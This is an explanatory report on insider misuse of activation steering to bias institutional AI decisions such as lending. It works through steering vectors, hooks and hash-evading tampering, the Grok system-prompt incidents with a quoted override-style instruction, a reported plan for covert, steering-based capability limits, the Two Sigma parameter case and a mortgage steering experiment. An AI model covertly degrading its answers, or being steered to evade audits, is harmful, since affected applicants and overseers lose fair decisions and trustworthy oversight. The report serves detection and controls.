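# Insider misuse of activation steering to bias an institution's AI decisions

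## What activation steering is and where an insider could apply it

Activation steering is a technique for changing how a large language model behaves while it runs. Someone with access to the software that runs the model adds a chosen set of numbers to the model's intermediate calculations, which shifts its answers, for example by making them more cautious or more flattering. This does not require changing the model's instructions or its stored files. Researchers developed the method to study and control models, and it has legitimate uses, such as reducing bias. But an employee with the same access could bias the decisions of a bank, employer or investment fund that relies on a model, and an inspector who checked the logged prompts and the model's files would find nothing wrong with either.

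Lenders still rely only partly on language models. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) note in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* that language models are not standard as standalone credit-risk models and typically do worse than established predictive models on tabular data. They are more likely to be used to extract signals from free text, which the lender then combines with a conventional score. An insider who steered a model in that role would influence one input to the lending decision without controlling the outcome.

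### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which are stored in its files and stay fixed while it runs. Activations are the numbers the model computes for each input. If a bank sends two different loan applications to the same model, the model uses the same weights for both but computes different activations, because activations depend on the text.

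Current language models are mostly transformers, stacks of layers (often several dozen) that process text in short pieces called tokens. At each token, the model carries a running vector of activations called the residual stream. *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering models towards an organisation's values and compliance rules, explains that every layer reads from this stream and writes to it. The stream therefore holds the working representation from which the model produces its next token. Anyone who edits the stream partway up the stack changes the input to every later layer.

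The basic edit is a single addition:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at one layer, v is the steering vector (a direction associated with some concept), and α is the steering strength, which multiplies v. A negative α steers the model away from the concept. The software repeats the addition each time the model produces a token. Steering takes far less computation than fine-tuning, the usual way of adapting a model, because it requires no further training.

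The vector comes from contrasting examples. In the simplest recipe that *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes, a researcher runs two prompts through the model, one that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite, records the activations at one layer and subtracts. Contrastive Activation Addition, the more common method, does this for many pairs and takes the mean:

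v = (1/N) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

where xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ are the two members of pair i, and N is the number of pairs. Averaging matters because any one pair differs in accidents of wording as well as in the concept. If two pairs give differences of (0.2, 1.1, −0.9) and (−0.2, 0.9, −1.1), the mean is (0, 1, −1): the first number, where the pairs disagreed, cancels out, and the part they share survives.

An engineer usually applies the vector by attaching it to the running program. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses a forward hook, a small function that the software calls after a given layer finishes its computation and that can alter the result before it reaches the next layer. The intervention is therefore in the serving code, or in a setting which that code reads, rather than in the model's files.

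### A toy decision

Suppose a model whose residual stream has only three numbers must approve or deny a loan. After it has processed the application, the stream holds h = (2, 1, 0). The last step of the model compares the two possible answers, and its weights amount to an approve-minus-deny readout, u = (0.5, −0.2, 0.4). Multiply each number in h by its counterpart in u, add the results, and a positive total means approval:

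(2 × 0.5) + (1 × −0.2) + (0 × 0.4) = 0.8

Now someone steers the model with v = (0, 1, −1) at a strength of 2. The stream becomes (2, 3, −2), and the total becomes

(2 × 0.5) + (3 × −0.2) + (−2 × 0.4) = −0.4

The applicant gets a denial even though the prompt, the model's weights, and the application are unchanged.

The steering lowered the margin by 1.2, and in this simple model it lowers every applicant's margin by the same amount. A strong applicant who began at 2.0 still gets the loan, with a margin of 0.8, but applicants who began between 0 and 1.2 are now refused. The steering therefore changes the outcome in borderline cases, where a refusal looks least odd to a reviewer.

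The margin has a direct counterpart in real models. Tripathy and Buckmann, both at the Bank of England, read mortgage decisions from the difference between a model's scores for "approve" and "deny". The uniform shift carries over less well, because later layers transform the stream in complicated ways. The same vector can change the margin a lot for one input and hardly at all for another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found the method unreliable for many behaviours. An insider therefore cannot assume that a vector will work on every file. This variation also complicates detection, because a biased deployment may not show a uniform bias.

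The value of α is also hard to interpret by itself. The typical size of the numbers in the residual stream varies by layer and model, so a strength of 2 may have a large effect at one layer and a negligible one at a later layer. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore also measures each push relative to the usual scale of the stream at the layer where it is added. The push in the toy example is large by this measure, with a length of about 2.8 compared with only 2.2 for the stream. An auditor who found only "α = 2" in a configuration log would need to know the vector, the layer and the model before concluding anything about its effect.

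### Changing a feature and editing a file

People sometimes use the phrase "changing feature weights" for both activation steering and editing a model's stored weights. A feature is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Researchers find features with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which split the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Steering turns a feature up or down while the model runs by adding or subtracting a multiple of its direction. Editing the stored weights changes every copy of the model loaded from those files.

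In the toy model, editing the weights can produce the same result as steering. If the stream stays at (2, 1, 0) and the first number of the readout is changed from 0.5 to −0.1, the margin is again −0.4. The applicant cannot tell which method was used, but an investigator can. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if even one byte of the file is altered. An institution that recorded the model's hash at approval can compute it again and detect an edit to the weights. Steering does not change the weight files, so their hash will still match.

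Edits to stored weights are also dangerous. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* reports that Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor in a model by modifying a handful of its neurons. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that converted a steering intervention into a modification of the weights. After that conversion, the change is stored in the weights, so the hash reveals it as it would any other edit.

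A matching hash is therefore good evidence that a file is unaltered, but it is poor evidence about a decision because it doesn't show whether the server loaded that file or what the surrounding code did to the activations afterwards. Answering those questions requires attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of which software a machine is running.

### Motives, roles and places

In this threat model, an insider is a person with legitimate access to the serving stack, or an attacker using that person's access. The serving stack is everything that turns a request into an answer: model files, prompts, adapters, steering settings, software and hardware.

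An insider might want to favour a particular applicant, perhaps a relative or someone who has paid them to do it. They could also harm a whole group out of prejudice or a wish to move business elsewhere. Or they might want higher pay, if their bonus depends on the model's output. At the hedge fund Two Sigma, for example, an employee secretly changed the parameters of trading models, although that case involved no language model.

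An insider's motive affects what evidence remains. A steering vector acts on every application processed while it is active, so an insider who wants to help one person has to switch it on and then off again. A single approval leaves no statistical pattern, but a good log would record the switching. An insider who wants to disadvantage a group can leave the setting unchanged for months. Each refusal looks ordinary, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares many decisions. An insider motivated by pay needs to change the totals, which colleagues already watch.

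Few employees have the access that steering requires. A loan officer who types applications into a form cannot reach the model's activations. The engineers who deploy the model, the administrators of the machines it runs on, and contractors or software suppliers whose code runs in the same process can. In *Visual Input based Steering for Output Redirection (VISOR)*, written for the security company HiddenLayer, Balakrishnan and Phute (2025) attribute this access to companies that build models, insiders with privileged access and supply-chain attackers, and add that businesses which license a model behind an interface cannot touch its internals. Their list understates the access of institutions that run open-weight models, whose weights the developer has published. When a bank downloads such a model and runs it on its own machines, the bank's engineers have all the access that a developer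 would have.

Steering is one of several ways insiders could bias a decision. They could also alter the model's weights or load an adapter, a small set of extra trained weights that changes the model's behaviour. They could rewrite the serving code or the prompt, or tamper with the post-processing code that turns the model's answer into the institution's decision, for example by moving a cut-off score. Who has access to each of these depends on who runs the model.

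| Where the change sits | Does it alter the hash of the weight files? | Institution's staff, using a provider's interface | Institution's staff, running the model themselves | Provider's staff, running the model for customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adapter | Only if merged into the weights | Only through a fine-tuning service, if the provider sells one | Yes | Yes |
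| Steering setting | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Serving code | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, by adding text of their own |
| Post-processing | No | Yes | Yes | Only before the answer leaves their systems |

The table has "rarely" because a few providers offer steering as a product. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) mentions one, the interpretability company Goodfire, whose interface let customers adjust individual features. With most commercial models, a dishonest employee of the customer would have to work through the prompt or the post-processing, both of which the customer can inspect. The provider's employees could steer the model, and the customer could not directly check whether they had. An institution that brings the model in-house can inspect every part of the system, but its own engineers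 can then change any of it.

Steering does not require rare skill or private tools. Aidakhmetov and colleagues point out that it is a standard setting in llama.cpp, a popular program for running open-weight models. Yan and colleagues audited eight open-source steering libraries and distribution platforms, including llama.cpp's, one from IBM, and an extension to the serving program vLLM. They found no digital signatures or hash checks on the steering files. Steering plugins ran with the highest privileges and could read and write the residual stream at any layer. The tools neither logged what a plugin did nor monitored the stream for anomalies. The audit focused on outside attackers who upload a doctored plugin and wait for someone to download it, but the missing log matters at least as much with an insider, who already has permission to load files. On this evidence, an institution will have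 to build its own logging around such a library.

Legitimate uses of steering make misuse harder to detect. Balakrishnan and Phute suggest that a bank could steer its model to keep lending fair. Finding a steering vector in such a bank's serving stack would not prove misuse, so an investigator would have to check whether the vector and its strength are the ones someone approved.

### Changes that leave readable text: the Grok incidents

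An insider who biases a model through its prompt leaves evidence that anyone with access to the logged instructions can read. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had two such cases in 2025 with its chatbot Grok.

In February, users of the social network X noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. The line read "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Nolan's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that a former OpenAI employee who had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture" had pushed the change without asking anyone for confirmation. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. Babuschkin said that Musk had not been involved and that the system was working as it should, because the prompts were open to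 inspection. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that the prompt also contained an instruction not to display it, which gives some reason to doubt that openness. Babuschkin called this instruction a precaution against the text slipping into answers by accident.

The second, more obvious incident began on May 14, when Grok started answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Newsday (2025) reported that the computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and received a paragraph on attacks on white farmers. Chatbot answers normally vary, but these made nearly identical points each time. Golbeck concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response and made a mistake that caused it to appear far more often than intended.

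xAI's statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* printed in full, blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time. The change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had circumvented the existing review process for prompt changes. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed. It did not name the person responsible, and it did not explain what exactly had changed or how the change got past review.

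The prompt may not have been the only influence on Grok's answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) observed that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed softer after xAI had withdrawn the February instruction. In tests that April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of the two men, although according to xAI the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected other controls, such as fine-tuning on the server or adjustments to output probabilities. When someone asked for transparency about these too, Babuschkin replied "Good point". The evidence for such controls is weak, since a routine model update could have had the same effect, and nothing in the episode points to steering in particular. But outsiders could not settle the question, because they could read only the prompt and no other part of the system.

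Publishing prompts does seem to help expose changes to them. In July 2025 users spotted another revision, which told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported the complaints that followed. Publication would not expose steering, because the published text would be the same whether or not a steering vector was active. Daniel Beaglehole, who worked on a steering method at UC San Diego, has said that people instinctively "control and monitor AI models through natural language", while the networks work through internal mathematics. According to the university's account of that method, it can also boost political bias.

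Mandatory review, another of xAI's remedies, would help against steering if it covered serving code and steering settings as well as prompts. A monitoring team, also among the remedies, would help only with answers that look wrong. People noticed the May change because it misfired and anyone on X could read the misfires side by side, whereas a loan applicant sees one decision and has nothing to compare it with.

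### The public record on steering

As of December 2026, there is no publicly known case of an insider using activation steering to bias an institution's decisions. Perhaps nobody has tried it, but an institution could also have missed a case, because steering leaves no trace in the prompt and the common tools don't log it. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence of safety.

The closest public episode concerns a company's own policy. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the model's system card, a document of safety disclosures, described new limits on requests for help with building frontier language models. According to the passage reproduced in Willison (2026), the safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and would make the model less effective by "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Anthropic expected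 them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Researchers protested within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the limits visible. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), such requests now go openly to a model from the company's Opus line instead.

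The company adopted this policy itself and disclosed it, though deep in a long document, so this was not insider misuse. The passage shows that a leading provider considered steering fit for live traffic and expected customers not to see it, but does not show how much steering vectors contributed compared with the other two methods.

Commenters disagreed about whether customers could have worked it out for themselves. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that a researcher would never know whether a given request had set off the limits, and so could not report false alarms. One commenter replied that a determined state would study the model for a few hours and learn to recognise the degraded answers. Another doubted this, arguing that someone who had never seen the model work at full strength on such tasks would struggle to tell when it had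 been weakened. A bank's staff are in much the same position. They see the running model's decisions, but have no unsteered decisions to compare them with unless the bank keeps a trusted copy, which is a separately held and approved version of the model and its software.

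## Two Sigma: an employee secretly changes the parameters of trading models

The closest real case to insider steering comes from Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund manager that trades largely on computer models' forecasts. US regulators say that from November 2021 to August 2023, one of its researchers made unauthorized changes to the settings of fourteen models that were trading clients' money. The models' approved code did not change.

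The public record comes mainly from two sets of legal proceedings, which carry different weight. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, issued an order against Two Sigma, which settled without admitting the findings. In September 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors brought separate cases against the researcher, Jian Wu. Their claims about Wu's conduct and motives are allegations.

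### Locked code and an open database

A trading model of this kind consists of code, which sets out a calculation, and parameters, which are numbers the code looks up when it runs, such as how heavily to count one input or how far to trim a forecast. Two Sigma stored the code in a locked file known as the Jar and the parameters in a database called celFS, which many employees had permission to write to. Anyone with that permission could change what an approved model did without changing the approved file.

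According to the SEC's order, employees had been warning about this since March 2019, two years and eight months before the first unauthorised change.

In May 2022, an accidental overwrite occurred in the database. This showed what a deliberate change could do, since both need the same permission. The secret changes had been going on for about six months by then, and checking who else had recently altered live parameters might have exposed them.

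The firm introduced a ticket system for parameter changes the next month. An employee filed a request, and the change went through without prior review. Such tickets can help an investigator later because they record who asked for what and when, but they don't stop anyone from making a change, and they can make an uncontrolled process look controlled. The unauthorised changes continued for another fourteen months and eventually numbered in the dozens.

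The changes came to light in the summer of 2023. According to the SEC, this happened once Two Sigma began monitoring the database. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Money Stuff's *Two Sigma Had a Rogue Calibrator* (2023), reported instead that executives noticed some of the firm's models had become more correlated with one another than expected, and traced this to Wu. Both accounts can be true, since unusual correlations would reveal a problem with certain models and database records would show who had changed them. The newspaper described changes made in two stages over the previous year, while the SEC later described dozens of changes over twenty-one months.

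### What a decorrelation parameter does

The settings at issue included decorrelation parameters, which control how much of a model's forecast the software removes because other models already supply it. If ten models all predict that a share will rise and the firm treats those predictions as independent, it will buy far too much of that share.

Two Sigma's own formula is surely more complicated, but a simplified one shows the effect:

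f = r − λs

Here r is the model's raw forecast, s is the part of r that existing models supply, λ is the decorrelation parameter, and f is the forecast sent to the trading system. The software removes all of the overlap at λ = 1 and none of it at λ = 0.

Take four shares, A to D. The existing models forecast (2, −2, 0, 0), meaning that A will rise by 2%, B will fall by 2%, and they have no view on the others. A new model's raw forecast is (2, −2, 1, −1). It agrees about A and B and adds a view on C and D. The overlap is therefore (2, −2, 0, 0), and with λ = 1 the new model passes on

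(2, −2, 1, −1) − (2, −2, 0, 0) = (0, 0, 1, −1)

which is only what it has added. With λ = 0 it passes on the whole raw forecast.

Suppose the firm adds the existing and new forecasts and takes positions in proportion to the total. Changing λ from 1 to 0 changes the total from (2, −2, 1, −1) to (4, −4, 1, −1). The firm doubles its bets on A and B although nobody has learned anything new about either company. The correlation between the new model's forecasts and the existing ones rises from zero to about 0.89, which is the kind of signal the Journal's sources described.

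The SEC's civil suit against Wu describes the same mechanism. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), Wu told the firm that his models were generating unique forecasts when his changes had made them "effectively replicate" the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. As a result, the firm bought and sold securities in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that departed from its intended strategies.

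The toy model also shows why a researcher might gain from this. At λ = 1, the new model gets credit only for its views on C and D. At λ = 0, it also appears to have predicted A and B, so it looks good if the existing models are good. Investment Executive's *Quant developer allegedly duped firm* reports the accusation that Wu's models mimicked the firm's successful ones and so seemed to deliver strong returns of their own.

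A reviewer who read the line f = r − λs would find nothing wrong with it, because the line is correct and the change does not alter it. Setting λ to zero leaves the code running but stops it from removing any overlap.

### Gains for some funds, losses for others

The changes caused some funds to overperform by more than $400 million and others to underperform by about $165 million, according to the SEC's order. Two Sigma repaid the losses. The first press reports gave slightly higher figures, $450 million and $170 million. According to those reports, the funds that gained included some in which the firm's executives and employees invest, while clients bore most of the losses.

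Matt Levine joked in Money Stuff, his Bloomberg column, that an employee whose tweak earns clients a net $280 million has arguably done good work and might expect a bonus. More seriously, he argued that the change probably did not reliably improve performance, but raised returns for a while by taking more risk. In the toy example, doubling the bet on A and B doubles both the gain when the forecast is right and the loss when it is wrong. As Levine put it, "sometimes higher returns are a leading indicator of trouble," so a firm that sells uncorrelated returns should worry about an unexplained gain.

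Two Sigma took nearly two years to catch the manipulation, although manipulation for higher pay should be the easiest kind to catch because it shows up in overall results. Many of those results changed in a direction that pleased people, and staff are less likely to search a parameter database for the cause of a profit than for the cause of a loss. A lender could miss manipulation for the same reason. If somebody steered its model towards approving more loans during a good year for the economy, revenue would rise at once and the defaults would come later.

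### The charges against Wu

Wu joined Two Sigma in 2018 and became a senior vice president. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* that it had charged him with one count each of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. Each count carries a maximum sentence of 20 years.

In the indictment, prosecutors also allege that Wu secretly tested models on data sets that misrepresented how they would perform after release. If so, the firm's approval was unsound from the start, because it relied on evidence from the person who stood to benefit. They allege that after the firm uncovered the scheme, Wu made more unauthorised parameter changes to hide the earlier ones. Two Sigma fired him in 2024.

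The alleged cover-up illustrates why inspectors need more than the current contents of a parameter store, which show only the most recent values. To find out what a model was doing at an earlier date, they need a history of every change, stored where the people making the changes cannot edit it.

Prosecutors put Wu's inflated year-end compensation at about $23 million. This appears to be his total compensation for 2022, and the public summaries do not state how much of it he would have earned without the alleged misconduct. For comparison, Wu told a court that the firm had paid him $4.2 million in 2020 and $2.8 million in 2021, according to a Bloomberg story carried by ThinkAdvisor. His pay therefore rose about eightfold in 2022, the first full year of the alleged scheme.

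Outsiders may have noticed the jump in pay before the firm acted. *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025), an article in the local newspaper West Side Spirit, describes an anonymous post on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu in January 2023, with a bar chart of a quantitative researcher's pay that ended at $23.5 million. The post spread widely, and people in the industry guessed that its author worked at Two Sigma. The newspaper suggests that the post led to Wu's downfall, but the evidence is thin because the post was anonymous and the firm did not suspend Wu until August. Still, a sudden rise in what a researcher earns from a model is a sensible reason to check how the model has changed.

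In a separate suit, the SEC seeks the return of Wu's gains with interest, a civil penalty, an injunction and an order barring him from the investment advice business. The government also wants to take his Manhattan apartment, which prosecutors say he bought with part of the money.

Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. As of December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of an arrest, a plea or a judgment in either case.

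### Wu's reply

Wu has given his side only in a court filing from December 2023, almost two years before the charges, so it does not address everything in them. He had asked a court to make Two Sigma name the employees who had spoken to investors and journalists about him, and he planned to sue them for defamation. According to ThinkAdvisor, Wu denied responsibility in the filing and blamed any loss on "Two Sigma's abysmally weak controls and reckless investments decisions". He said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. He also connected the poor controls to a feud between the firm's two founders, which Two Sigma had disclosed to regulators as a material risk. West Side Spirit reports that the matter ended in 2024, but not how.

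The SEC's findings support much of this. Employees had complained for years that too many people could write to the database, and the firm was slow to respond. But a weak control is not permission, and it doesn't explain the alleged attempt to hide the changes afterwards. The claim about common practice is harder to judge from public documents. If it is true, it helps Wu on intent, since a person who does what everyone else does may not think of it as deceit. It also makes the firm's position worse, because when dozens of researchers routinely change live models without asking, a dishonest change looks like all the others, and a monitoring system that flagged every unapproved change would produce mostly false alarms.

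A person close to the events offered a narrower defence to the Wall Street Journal, saying that Wu had adjusted how the models were calibrated but had not altered the models themselves. Calibration means setting a model's parameters. Firms do it more often and less formally than they rewrite code, because markets change and parameters go stale. A firm that sent every small adjustment to a committee would trade on outdated parameters. Aaron Brown, a veteran of quantitative finance who had no knowledge of the Two Sigma case, told the newspaper that well-run firms nevertheless have procedures to ensure that the proper people know about and approve every change, including recalibrations.

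Brown's argument is stronger. In the toy model, changing λ from 1 to 0 is a calibration, and it doubles the firm's position in two companies. Rewriting the code to run faster without changing any forecast would be a model change, but it would have no effect on clients. How much scrutiny a change needs depends on how it affects decisions, and whether it is called a calibration or a model change is a poor guide to that.

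### The firm's duties to its clients

Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties. The SEC faulted the firm itself for waiting about four years to deal with the weakness in celFS after learning of it.

The SEC relied on the ordinary law for investment advisers, the firms that manage other people's money in the United States. An adviser owes its clients a fiduciary duty, meaning it must act with care and in their interest. It must also supervise its staff, and adopt and carry out written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations of the law. None of these duties is specific to algorithms, but the SEC applied them to a database permission because that permission determined which trades clients' money went into.

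An adviser would therefore struggle to defend itself by pointing to an approved model file, since Two Sigma had one for every model in the case. The same reasoning would apply to an adviser that used a language model to choose investments and let engineering staff change the model's steering settings, although no regulator is known to have brought such a case. Two Sigma was penalized even though it repaid its clients.

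### The same gap in a language-model deployment

Most parts of the Two Sigma system have a close counterpart in the serving stack of a bank that runs its own language model.

| At Two Sigma | In a language-model deployment | What went wrong, or could |
|---|---|---|
| The Jar, a locked file of approved code | Signed weight files | The file stays intact while the model's behaviour changes |
| celFS, a database that many staff could write to | A store of adapters and steering settings | Anyone with write access can change live decisions |
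| The decorrelation parameter | The steering strength, α | One number turns an effect on or off |
| Tickets carried out without review | Deployment requests that software applies automatically | The request leaves a record but meets no obstacle |
| Late monitoring of the database | A log of every change to the store | Nobody notices until somebody starts to look |

The main lesson of the case, shown in the first two rows, is that approval of the code does not cover the parameters. An institution can sign its weight files and check the signature every time the model starts, which proves that the files have not changed since approval. Two Sigma's lock on the Jar gave it much the same assurance, and all fourteen models would have passed such a check. Approval needs to cover the whole combination that produces a decision, including any numbers the software reads as it runs.

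The risk in the row on steering strength also applies to steering used for a good purpose. Wu's alleged change switched off a safeguard, and an insider at a lender could do the same. Suppose the lender runs its model with an approved vector that reduces bias against some group of applicants. An insider who set the vector's strength to zero would bring the bias back. An auditor searching for unauthorised vectors would find none, because the store would contain only the approved vector, set to the wrong strength.

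The use of tickets is the part of this case most likely to recur elsewhere. Engineering teams often let software apply a configuration change as soon as an employee submits a ticket, because this is quick and avoids typing errors. That is sensible for most settings, but if a setting can change who gets a loan, someone other than the requester should have to approve the change before it takes effect. This principle is called segregation of duties. A firm that finds this too slow for routine adjustments could agree a permitted range in advance and send only larger changes to a reviewer. It would have to define the range by the effect on decisions, not by the value of α alone.

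### Where the comparison breaks down

The models in this case forecast prices. They were not language models, and nobody steered their activations. The case is evidence about how institutions guard model settings and how long an insider can exploit a gap, but not about whether steering would work well enough to bias a bank's decisions.

A steered language model is in some ways harder to review than a trading model. A colleague can understand what a decorrelation parameter means, and a competent reviewer who saw a ticket asking to set it to zero would have known what was about to happen. A steering vector is a list of thousands of numbers. A reviewer would learn almost nothing from reading them and would have to test the model with and without the vector.

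Two Sigma also had many other models for comparison. Fourteen models stood out once somebody looked at the correlations, because they had started to resemble the rest. A lender with a single model for reading loan applications has no others to compare it with and would need a trusted copy of that model instead.

The damage from a steered lending model would also be harder to work out. The figures for Two Sigma's gains and losses measure how each fund did against how it would otherwise have done. Because market prices are on record, a firm can estimate what trades the approved settings would have produced and what those trades would have earned. A lender could rerun old applications through an unsteered copy of its model to find the people who were rejected because of the steering. It could not find out whether they would have repaid, because it never lent them the money. A refund like the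 one Two Sigma paid its clients would also not give an applicant back a house that somebody else has since bought.

Wu's alleged changes were in one respect easier to detect than activation steering, because they stayed in a database for months at a time and affected every trade the models made. A firm that took a snapshot of its settings every night would have caught them, but it could miss steering that an insider switched on for one application. To catch that, the firm would have to log which settings were active for each decision.

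## Mortgage decisions: an experiment by Bank of England researchers

The Two Sigma case leaves open whether steering could bias a lender's decisions. The most direct evidence comes from Tripathy and Buckmann, who tested this on mortgage applications in May 2026. They added one vector to the activations of an open-weight model that had treated applicants with Black-associated and White-associated names alike, and this turned nearly all of a small sample of approvals into refusals. Their paper is a preliminary draft and presents their own views, not the Bank's.

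### The audit before steering

In a matched-pair audit, researchers submit applications that are identical except for one attribute and compare the decisions. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used this design in a 2004 study of hiring, sending employers fictitious résumés under different names. Tripathy and Buckmann built 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications in the same way. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, county and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value). Only the names differed, and they came from lists of 15 Black-associated and 15 White-associated names.

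The researchers gave these applications to Gemma-3-12B, a 48-layer model from Google with 12 billion weights. Their software allowed only two replies, A for approve and B for deny. Approval rates rose with credit scores from about 600 upwards, which suggests that the model was processing the files sensibly. An earlier version of Gemma that had not been trained to follow instructions approved every application.

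Gemma approved 409 of the 1,500 applications with White-associated names (27.27%) and 407 of the 1,500 with Black-associated names (27.13%). Its answers differed in 22 pairs, with only the White-named applicant approved in 12 and only the Black-named applicant in 10. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses only these 22 pairs. If each were decided by a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur 83% of the time (p = 0.83), so the audit gave no sign of bias. The decision margins did not differ significantly either.

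### How much a clean audit covers

Other researchers have found racial gaps in language models' mortgage recommendations. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, used real loan data and found that several generations of models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, stated the applicant's race in 197 simulated applications. The five open-weight models they tested quoted Black applicants rates that were on average 0.05 to 0.32 percentage points higher.

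Newer models do better when a name is the only clue to race. For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent about 40,000 requests on hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple testing. They warn against treating such a result as proof that a model is fair, because an audit covers only the format and wording it tests. The models also nearly always recognised the exercise as a fairness test when they ranked identical candidates side by side.

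The same model can appear even-handed or biased depending on which clue about the applicant researchers vary. Tripathy and Buckmann found Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as even-handed between names as Gemma. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on 8,373 real US applications, varying the neighbourhood instead of the name. They presented each application once with its actual neighbourhood's relative income and minority share, and once with the figures for a mostly White neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. For applications from majority-Hispanic parts of New York, Llama denied 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the altered copies.

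Agarwal and colleagues also looked at the reasons the models gave. Mistral-7B denied both versions of an application at almost the same rate, but it usually listed more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood version. A rejected applicant has to address those reasons before reapplying. An audit that varied only names and counted only approvals would have missed both problems, and would also miss steering that had the same effects.

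### The difference vector

Tripathy and Buckmann next examined how Gemma processed the names internally. They used Contrastive Activation Addition, but contrasted the two names in each pair instead of opposed prompts. They took the activations at the last token, where the model is about to answer, and at each layer subtracted the average for White names from the average for Black names. The length of the resulting vector grew from about 0 at the first layer to about 1,200 at the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 at the last. It would have stayed close to zero throughout if Gemma had discarded the names.

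The researchers conclude that Gemma amplifies a demographic signal while learning not to act on it. The raw lengths of the difference vector exaggerate the amplification, because in many transformers the whole residual stream gets longer with depth. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, a post on the Alignment Forum, measured growth of about 4.5% per layer through most of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. Over 36 layers, that compounds to nearly a fivefold increase. In Gemma, the difference vector was about 1% of the size of the stream at both layer 24 and layer 46, so the signal grew roughly in proportion to the stream over the second half of the network.

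The Alignment Forum post suggests that old information loses its share of the growing stream as later layers write ever larger vectors over it, unless some of those layers write it again. If that is right, Gemma kept rewriting a signal that made no visible difference to its decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann's claim that the model suppresses information about names instead of deleting it is therefore better supported than the claim that the model amplifies it.

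### Turning approvals into refusals

For the steering tests, the researchers drew 100 pairs at random. Gemma had approved 32 of the White-named applications and 31 of the Black-named ones. For the 32 approved White-named applications, the researchers added the difference vector to Gemma's activations, which pushed them towards the average for Black-associated names. They tried every second layer at strengths from 5 to 40. In layers 18 to 24, a strength of 40 flipped nearly all the approvals to refusals. Steering in the early or late layers had little effect.

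The weak effect in late layers was puzzling because the difference vector is longest there. The late vectors might have been computational noise, or a real signal that the model no longer used at that depth. To find out, the researchers added vectors from layers 40, 42, 44 and 46 at layer 24, which they call cross-layer steering. The vector from layer 46 flipped all 32 approvals at a strength of only 10. The researchers concluded that the late vectors carry a real signal, because noise should have had no systematic effect.

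The cross-layer result looks stronger than it is, because the same strength multiplies a longer vector. Suppose, for illustration, that the stream is a quarter as long at layer 24 as at layer 46. Two vectors that each amount to 1% of their own layer's stream would then have lengths of 300 and 1,200:

40 × 300 = 12,000 (layer 24's own vector at strength 40)

10 × 1,200 = 12,000 (layer 46's vector at strength 10)

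The two pushes would be the same size, and the late vector's advantage at low strengths would come entirely from its length. Wu, Zhao and Chen ran into the same problem in a different comparison in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026). With raw strengths, steering seemed to work better in larger models, but the trend disappeared once they corrected how they measured it, for instance by sizing each push relative to the stream.

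In the cross-layer test, a direction taken from layer 46 still changed decisions when added at layer 24. This would be surprising if the direction were random, but the researchers did not test a random direction of the same length.

### The size of the push

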